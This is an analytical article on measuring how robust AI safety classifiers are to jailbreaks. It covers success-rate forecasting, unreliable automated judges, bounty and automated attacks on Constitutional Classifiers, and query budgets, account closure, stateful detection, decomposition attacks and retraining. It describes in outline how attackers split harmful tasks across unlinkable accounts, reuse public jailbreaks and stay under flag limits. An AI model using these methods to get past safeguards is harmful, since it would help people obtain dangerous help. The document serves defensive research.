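An alternative is to estimate each request's success rate θ separately and put it into 1 − (1 − θ)^N, but this underestimates the risk for the requests that matter most, those with no successes in testing. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated rate is zero, and the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. Its true rate could still be one in 500, which would give 1,000 attempts an 86% chance of at least one success.

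Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two automated judges. They predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the first 100 and then measured it. Some of the results for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Attack, model and judge | Observed | SABER | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
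| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, second judge | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, second judge | 92.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

Over all twelve combinations, SABER was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the separate estimates. Its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve, which would lead a defender to underestimate the risk, but only one was off by more than four points. Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to estimate from 200 attempts per request how many attempts it would take to break 95% of requests. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

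Testing with too few attempts per request can also lead developers to misjudge which attack is stronger and prepare for the wrong one. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM beat random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, but by 15 attempts the random changes were ahead.

SABER needs some successful attempts, though. If every attempt on every request fails, the best-fitting distribution has all its weight at zero, and the method predicts no risk at any budget. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in this situation in FAR.AI's tests. A developer who has seen no successful attacks has to go back to the rule of three or find a way to learn more from each failure.

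### Learning from near misses

A tester can learn more from a failed attempt by measuring how close it came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that always seems to produce a refusal may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The developer can compute the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model without waiting for the model to write it.

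When an attacker makes n queries, most of the danger comes from the query most likely to succeed. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how such maximums grow with n. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, the score that only one query in n exceeds grows linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

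Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The exponent shrank by a third when n grew tenfold, from 6 to 4, and a straight line in ψ means that it keeps shrinking by a third:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 |
| 10,000 | 10^-2.67, or about 0.2% |
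| 100,000 | 10^-1.78, or about 1.7% |

In this example, the test predicts a serious weakness at 100 times the scale, even though it would almost certainly have recorded no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

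The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Errors this large are unsurprising for a line fitted to ten points. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that a weakness is likely to appear at scale, but it is too rough to use as p in a bound on the attacker's chances.

The developer of a safety classifier can similarly see from its scores how close each blocked prompt came to the threshold. In principle, the developer could use the same method to forecast the lowest score among 100,000 harmful prompts from the lowest few scores among 1,000. Jones and colleagues studied the answers of language models, so it remains to be tested whether classifier scores follow the same straight line.

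### Who decides what counts as a success

All of these estimates depend on correctly judging whether each attempt succeeded. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers use language models as judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had already classed all the answers as harmful. By the study's counts, human raters agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). On a sample of these answers, half of them truly harmful, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench judge that Feng and colleagues also used, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests.

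The coin toss comparison is harsher than an ordinary test would be because the sample includes only answers that another judge had classed as harmful, rightly or wrongly. It leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, as well as harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. But repeated attempts select for the difficult cases that the sample does include. Suppose a judge wrongly classes 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. After 100 attempts, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear broken on 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, of requests. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

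The choice of judge also matters for the power laws. SABER's average error of 1.66 points is the gap between its predictions and the success rates measured with a judge. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate measured after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, a larger difference than the extrapolation error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. Taking a vote among judges helped little because they often made the same mistakes.

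For a clean record, the opposite error is the dangerous one. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that their automated judge, which combines three separate scores, raised false alarms on 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If a judge misses a share m of single successes, zero recorded successes in n attempts only show that

p ≤ 3 / (n · (1 − m))

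With m at 23.6%, the rule of three becomes a rule of 3.9, which is a small correction.

The effect on universal jailbreaks can be much larger because they have to reach a threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48 on average, but it needs 54 to count as universal. These misses could partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they probably aren't the main reason. Without any jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of Grok's biology requests and nearly all of Gemini's before the model could answer, far more than in any other domain, which suggests that both have a dedicated biology filter. The judge also detected ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. The labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7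 and GPT-5.5 included no successful jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on the best-defended models is unknown.

### Attempts of a different kind

Every method here also assumes that the attacker draws attempts from the same distribution as the tester. FAR.AI's results show how much success rates can change when this assumption fails, even with the same 67 techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the expert chose. For Grok 4.5, the share rose from 6.3% to 77%. The domains with high success rates were nearly the same under both methods, so the random search was still a good guide to where the weaknesses were, but it greatly underestimated how often a skilled person would succeed.

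A tester can allow for some difference of this kind. Suppose the attacker is at most M times as likely as the tester to choose any given attempt. The attacker's success rate per attempt is then at most M times the tester's, so n clean tests give

p ≤ 3M/n

and the number of clean tests needed to hold q attempts to 5% rises from about 60q to 60qM. The step from random to expert combinations on Gemini multiplied the success rate by 26, so M there was at least 26. To cover ten attempts by such an expert, a tester would need about 15,000 clean random tests instead of 584.

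Nobody knows M for a real attacker, and for some attackers it is very large. An attacker who has learned from feedback which combination works will send that one every time. If the tester would draw that combination once in 100 million attempts, M is 100 million, and covering even a single query by this attacker would take about six billion clean tests.

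## What adaptive attacks have shown about measured robustness

Anthropic has asked large groups of people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, and others have since attacked the same defence using different methods. Comparing the results gives some idea of how well a test that finds no successful attack predicts robustness to attackers who work differently from the testers.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025

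In an automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. The 4.4% is the success rate of a fixed list of prompts, which didn't change in response to the classifiers' decisions.

In a two-month bounty programme, 183 human testers, who could adapt their attacks, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

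In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a system designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the attacks.

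Those totals include only people who got past at least one question. Counting everyone who tried gives 13,960 users, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. Participants therefore spent a total of either 3,700 hours or over 10,000, depending on who is counted, to produce one universal jailbreak. The winners themselves needed far less time than either figure, because the test lasted seven days and no individual can have spent more than 168 hours on it.

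One success also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If universal jailbreaks occur at a constant average rate, one in 3,700 hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours per jailbreak, at 95% confidence. The public result doesn't show that the public system was weaker than the prototype, because even if the prototype had the same rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would go 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak 44% of the time.

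Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target, which favoured the attackers, as did the automatic grader described earlier. In ordinary service, Anthropic could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the system against any attacks those users had found.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems: their own version of the 2025 pair of filters, an exchange classifier, a two-stage system without a probe, and the final system, which has a probe. Paid testers attacked each one. The table counts attacks that met the researchers' criterion for a serious vulnerability, which was succeeding on more than five of the eight questions.

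| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system is much cheaper to run. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

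The evidence that the final system is more robust is much weaker. Its rate of serious vulnerabilities is about a quarter of the old pair's, but that rate comes from a single vulnerability. If the final system were only as robust as the old pair and the discoveries were independent, it would do at least this well by luck about 15% of the time. The evidence that the three newer systems as a group are more robust is somewhat stronger. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to them, against 13 in 695,000 to the old pair, and luck alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction less than 5% of the time. The guarded models and some of the test questions also differed, so the classifiers may not account for the whole gap.

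Anthropic emphasises that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers found four for the old pair, or about one per 174,000 queries. At that rate, even the old pair would go 198,000 queries without a universal jailbreak about a third of the time.

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery in each of the other systems took less time. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if both systems are equally hard to attack. In the two-stage system without a probe, discoveries took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one in the final system.

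Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for that two-stage system either, in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the bounty programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attackers with other methods

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries, costing about $330, and for GPT-5's input classifier with 800,000 queries, costing about $210. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from closure.

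The original low figures may have been accurate for the attacks that produced them. But a failed search puts an upper bound on the success rate of only that kind of search, and a new method can produce attempts that the old one would almost never have produced. FAR.AI's estimate that a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost more than $14,200 has the same limitation, because it assumes FAR.AI's own random search.

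A successful attack is firmer evidence than a failed one. An attacker who reliably succeeds with 660,000 queries shows that P_q, the best attacker's chance of success, is high at that budget. The institute's result is therefore an upper bound on how many queries the best attacker needs under those test conditions, though a better attack might need far fewer. The 3,700 hours of mostly failed attempts by other people don't establish a lower bound.

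The guarantees from earlier sections are of little use at this scale. The counting bound limits an attacker who gets 660,000 one-bit answers only if the blind success probability is below 2^-660,000.

### Hours, queries and dollars

The cases look very different depending on the unit:

| Attack | People's time | Queries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of Constitutional Classifiers | About 3,700 hours | Over 300,000 | $55,000 in prizes |
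| Automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers | Months of development | 660,000 | About $330 for queries |
| Automated attack on GPT-5's input classifier | Same development work | 800,000 | About $210 for queries |

The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers used about twice as many queries as the public test, but those queries cost less than a hundredth of what Anthropic paid in prizes. Breaking GPT-5's classifier took more queries than the automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers but less money, because each query cost about 0.026 cents rather than 0.05 cents. That difference in price depends on how much text each query contains and what the company charges for it, so it doesn't show which classifier is harder to fool.

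The $330 also excludes the researchers' time. If development took three months and a researcher costs $10,000 a month, labour would add $30,000, about 90 times the price of the queries. But the attacker pays for development only once, so attacking each additional target costs closer to $330.

A defender who sets a budget in dollars can easily get the number of queries wrong. At 0.05 cents per query, the $5,000 in the earlier example would buy ten million queries instead of 10,000.

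Developers sometimes report their own searches in GPU hours. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it has used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed $1 per GPU hour, that search would have cost over 2,000 times what the UK institute spent on queries to Constitutional Classifiers. GPU hours measure how long OpenAI searched, not how hard a jailbreak is to find with a better search, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is 2,000 times as hard to break.

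### How long experts need

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the leading companies' models, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. One of its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

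The ten minutes for the first model is roughly the time the expert needed to apply an attack that was already public, while the seven hours for the second includes inventing a new one. Some of the 40-fold increase would therefore disappear if somebody published the second attack and the company did nothing about it.

Xander Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and his *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives examples of how much they vary. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Changing only the subject of the request can change the time almost as much as six months of progress did.

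The Decoder reports that the institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattack requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier model took seven hours, but that figure was for biology, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

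An outsider would probably take longer than these experts, who had help as well as skill. OpenAI says that for the institute's biology tests it provided help such as unreleased versions of its safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some of its protections and account enforcement so that the testers could examine individual parts. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes it hard to estimate from the testers' hours how long a real attacker would need. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

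### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models because of a much more limited bypass. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after the government, the UK institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

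The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. News coverage supports the company's account. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW that Washington had restricted the models on national security grounds, but relied on Anthropic for the news that the restrictions had ended.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as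 a precaution.

That is a company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard to know whether officials disagreed about the facts or wanted a stricter standard. Either way, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak didn't settle whether the model was safe enough to remain available. P_q was already high on the day of release if a single narrow bypass counts as a win for the attacker, but if only a universal jailbreak counts, the Amazon report didn't change the measured record.

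Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic already knew the technique when it trained the classifier, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about how well it will block the next one. The figure is also a rate per attempt, so a persistent attacker might still get through. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would gain little.

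### Using a jailbreak again

All the figures above are for finding a jailbreak, and using one takes far fewer queries. The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers found a jailbreak that also worked on harmful questions the search hadn't used. With some extra prompting, the answers it produced scored 68% on average for technical detail, and 80.4% when the UK AI Security Institute took the best of 50 attempts at each question. Asking 100 new questions 50 times each takes 5,000 queries, less than 1% of the 660,000 that the search took.

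Someone who receives a copy of a working jailbreak doesn't have to search for one and may need only one query per question, so even a strict query budget offers little protection. The number of queries needed to find a jailbreak therefore limits the first attacker, but it limits later ones only if the first attacker keeps the jailbreak secret or the developer blocks it in time.

Developers can shorten that period. The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publishing and withheld the working jailbreaks, and both companies developed specific countermeasures. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. In these cases, the people who found the weakness wanted the company to know, but a criminal would have good reason to keep it secret, and the company would have to discover it from the traffic.

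Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the current proposal accounts for reuse. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that took 3,700 hours to find could still score high for ease of access if its discoverer posted it online.

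### Whether attacks now cost more

Anthropic accepts that no model is likely to be immune to jailbreaks, but says its classifiers make successful ones "very costly and high-effort to produce". The evidence supports this for the best-defended systems. The second model in the UK institute's comparison took far more expert time to jailbreak than the first, even allowing for the public attack. The institute also acknowledges that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. Few people seeking a weapon recipe could carry out the institute's own attack, which took months to develop and which a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce, even with the institute's help.

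The increase in robustness seems to come from deliberate work by the companies. In data from a public attack competition, the UK institute found that models' scores on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. A more capable model therefore probably won't be much harder to jailbreak if the company spends nothing on safeguards.

This also means that the effort needed to jailbreak a model has risen much less for some models than for others. FAR.AI argues in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that attackers can choose whichever model takes the least effort. A model that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak gives little protection if another model can give the same help after a ten-minute jailbreak. It gives more protection when it is the only model capable of the task, which is often true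 for a few months after a release. The UK AI Security Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available.

The effort needed for an attack can also fall again without any change to the classifier. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. The automated attack took months to develop, but anyone who rebuilds it can use it on the next system.

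The defenders' strongest objection to the $330 figure is that the attack was exempt from account closure. The institute says that repeated flags would probably lead to a ban in ordinary use. If just 1% of the 660,000 queries had been flagged and each account had been closed at its third flag, the attack would have needed about 2,200 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would have cost more than six times as much as the queries.

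## Enforcing a query budget and using it in a safety case

A bound for an attacker with q queries protects a service only if the service can stop that attacker from sending more. The service can limit how fast each account sends queries, close accounts that collect too many flags, check who is opening an account, and look for patterns across many queries. These measures also affect honest users, which limits how strict the service can be.

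### Rate limits and closed accounts

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. The attacker's budget is then

q = accounts × queries per day × days

where the days run for as long as the same version of the classifier stays in use. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day and a version that lasts 30 days, one account gets 30,000 queries. It takes 22 such accounts to send 660,000, the number that the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack used. A business that runs its customers' messages through the model may need more than 1,000 queries an hour, so a service can't apply one low limit to everyone.

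Closing an account at its b-th flag can greatly tighten the counting bound, but the false positive rate limits how small b can be. The final system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, including correct flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest user who sends 10,000 queries gets five flags on average. The table shows how many such users would lose their accounts if flags were independent. It also shows how many accounts the automated attack would have used up if the classifier had flagged half of the attack's 660,000 queries.

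| Account closes at flag number | Honest users with 10,000 queries who lose their account | Accounts used up by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 110,000 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 33,000 |
| 20 | fewer than 1 in a million | 16,500 |

Closing accounts at the third flag would drive away most heavy users. Closing them at the tenth looks better, but the estimate that an attack would then use up 33,000 accounts assumes that the classifier flags half of the attack's queries. If it flagged only 1%, the attack would use up 660 accounts.

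Honest users' flags aren't independent either, because they depend on what each person works on. If all the false positives fell on the 1% of users who work in biology, and those users sent as many queries as anyone else, the classifier would flag 5% of their queries, and they would reach a third flag after about 60.

A service can instead count only the flags among an account's last 1,000 queries. If 0.05% of honest users' queries are flagged, they average half a flag per 1,000 queries, so a limit of ten would almost never affect them. An attacker could stay under this limit by sending mostly harmless queries, but drawing 330,000 flags would then take about 37 million queries. Under a rate limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, sending them would take one account ten years, but 100 accounts only 37 days.

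### Why the count can mislead

The 33,000 accounts are an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get. If each account required an identity check that took ten minutes to get around, replacing them all would take 5,500 hours. But if a new account needs only an email address, closing the old one may achieve little. Strict identity checks also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to give them to a company. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, so large AI services may not be close to knowing who their users are.

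An attacker can also practise on a different model without using any of the target's query budget. In the counting bound, this raises the blind success probability, p0, but leaves q unchanged. Suppose one in five jailbreaks that work on a poorly defended model also work on the target, independently of each other. An attacker who starts with ten of them has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding within ten queries, which no realistic query limit would prevent.

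Shared findings have the same effect. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, notes that some jailbreaks that worked in its tests were built from material in public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. That person's query count starts at zero, even though other people have already done most of the search for a jailbreak.

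### Detecting related queries

A stateful defence can link queries that look unremarkable individually by comparing each new query with a record of recent ones. It converts every query to a list of numbers, called features, and raises a flag if the features of two queries are closer than a threshold τ. This can work well because automated attacks often send many slight variations of one input. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, cite one such defence that could force attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model.

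A larger τ catches more of the attacker's variations, but it also matches more unrelated queries from honest users. Hooda and colleagues prove a limit on detection in a simplified case. Each image is a list of d numbers, and ordinary images lie near different whole-number points. The defence rounds every number and flags an image that rounds to the same point as an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each number. If f is the false positive rate, then

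detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d · (1 − f)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With one number per image, β = 0.5 and f = 1%, the defence detects at most 69% of the variations.

For images with more numbers, the formula gives a limit on detection that is much too high. A variation escapes if any one of its numbers rounds differently, but (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d is the probability that all of them do. The correct factor is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d. With ten numbers per image, the published limit on detection is above 99.99% and the correct one is 3.2%. The theorem is still true, because detection cannot exceed the published limit, but the trade-off in this simplified case is far worse for the defence than the theorem implies.

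Their general theorem covers any features that roughly preserve distance. The distance between the features of two queries must lie between K_L and K_U times the distance between the queries themselves. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary queries. To keep the false positive rate at f, the defence can't set τ above K_U · M/(1 − f). It therefore can't detect a variation that differs from the original by more than

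(K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − f)

and the detection rate is at most the probability that the attacker's noise is smaller than this.

K_U is at least K_L, so this distance is at least M. The theorem therefore restricts detection only when the attacker's variations are farther from the original than two unrelated images are from each other on average. Most attacks don't require variations that large. Cutting f from 1% to 0.05% changes the distance by only about 1%, so the theorem helps little in choosing among the low false positive rates that a public service needs.

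The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off in practice. Hooda and colleagues tested two image defences, Blacklight and PIHA, on random samples of a million images from each of two collections (for one combination of defence and collection, they used 100,000 and extrapolated). A higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and more noise in the attacker's variations made this trade-off worse. But more noise also gave the attacker less accurate information about the classifier, so avoiding detection made the attack less effective.

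They didn't test text, where honest users often send nearly identical queries. A shop that sorts 10,000 customer complaints may send the same instructions each time with a different complaint at the end. A defence that flags similar text would flag the shop, but one that ignores shared instructions might miss an attacker who reuses a template.

### Harmful tasks spread over many queries

An attacker can avoid sending similar queries by splitting a harmful task, as in the factory example, into questions that are harmless on their own and combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on 50 biology questions that a weak model couldn't answer and well-guarded models usually refused. The attacker had twelve calls to the guarded model for each question. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3%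 of the time. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, conventional jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting.

These were multiple-choice questions, so 50.6% overstates how much an attacker would learn. But twelve calls is a tiny budget, and a filter that checks each query separately may raise few flags or none. Brown and colleagues therefore propose defences that analyse a user's past queries and answers together, and report that these show promise. They assume that each user keeps the same account, but acknowledge that attackers may change accounts to avoid detection.

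Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose one customer asks the chatbot whether the company has ruled out Hull, and another asks about York. The company's records look the same whether the two are strangers or partners who will compare answers. Sun and colleagues prove that no defence can distinguish these cases using the records alone, even with a perfect interpretation of every request and unlimited computing power.

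A defence may still be able to use account age. If the honest people who ask for a certain kind of help have long-standing accounts and the attacker's accounts are all new, the service can block such requests from new accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. It fails if honest people also make these requests from new accounts that look just like the attacker's.

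The tasks in their tests need about four pieces of help each. Suppose the service may block at most 1% of honest requests for such pieces and can't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones. It then blocks each of the attacker's requests at most 1% of the time, so the attacker gets all four pieces at least 96% of the time. An attacker who can retry after a block succeeds more often. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any low limit on blocking honest users, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as retries increase, whatever policy the service uses.

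They tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of help. A policy could block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the defences hadn't seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. The 0.5% limit is ten times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged, so a company with the same tolerance for false positives would need an even stricter limit.

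The result depends on attackers having a supply of accounts that the service can't link. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the record of requests, such as reliable identity checks, control over how people use the answers, or a cost for each new identity, none of which better classifiers alone will supply.

### Retraining to restart the count

If a developer replaces the classifier, answers from the old version may no longer help the attacker. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly a classifier can learn to block a new jailbreak. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per strategy, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these and harmless prompts. They adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal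 rate roughly unchanged.

Averaged over three guarded models, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by more than 15 for modified versions that the defence hadn't seen. Most of the benefit came from the extra examples. Retraining without them left an average success rate of 12% over both groups of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 variations.

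Peng and colleagues chose the modified versions in advance, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the retrained classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the retraining works might design strategies to exploit it. The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the answer, which is harder when each answer is harmless on its own. The results show only that retraining blocks a known strategy and its close variants.

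Retraining the classifier resets the attacker's query count only if the new version's weaknesses are independent of everything the attacker has learned. Even then, the risk accumulates across versions. If an attacker has at most a 1% chance against each monthly version, the chance of at least one success in a year can be as high as 12%. Each new version also has to be tested from scratch. To limit an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success, a developer who retrains every day would need to run about 58,000 new tests every day without a failure.

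Retraining also happens after the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues say that it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer can cause serious harm. Retraining is more useful when an attacker needs a jailbreak to keep working for weeks, because the developer then has time to find and block it.

### From measured effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't give dangerous help, or that safeguards keep the risk low even though it can. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer, who has to show that the assistant adds less than some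 threshold T to the expected harm from misuse.

The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represent a path to large-scale harm, and paid testers try to get them answered. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after each hour of work. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unguarded model's.

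Clymer and colleagues assess account closure separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. The developer thus converts closed accounts into hours, much as the 33,000 accounts were converted into 5,500 hours above.

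The next step converts the extra hours into a lower chance of success. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would make Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the novice makes the same progress later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance that an attempt has succeeded after a given time. The expected harm per year is then

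R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer computes R with the guarded assistant and subtracts R with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the second case uses the curve for the unguarded assistant, which is evidently a slip.)

In a hypothetical example, an attacker spends two extra days getting each day's worth of requests past the safeguards, and so needs 90 days to do what would take 30 days without them.

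| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 180 days | 10% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

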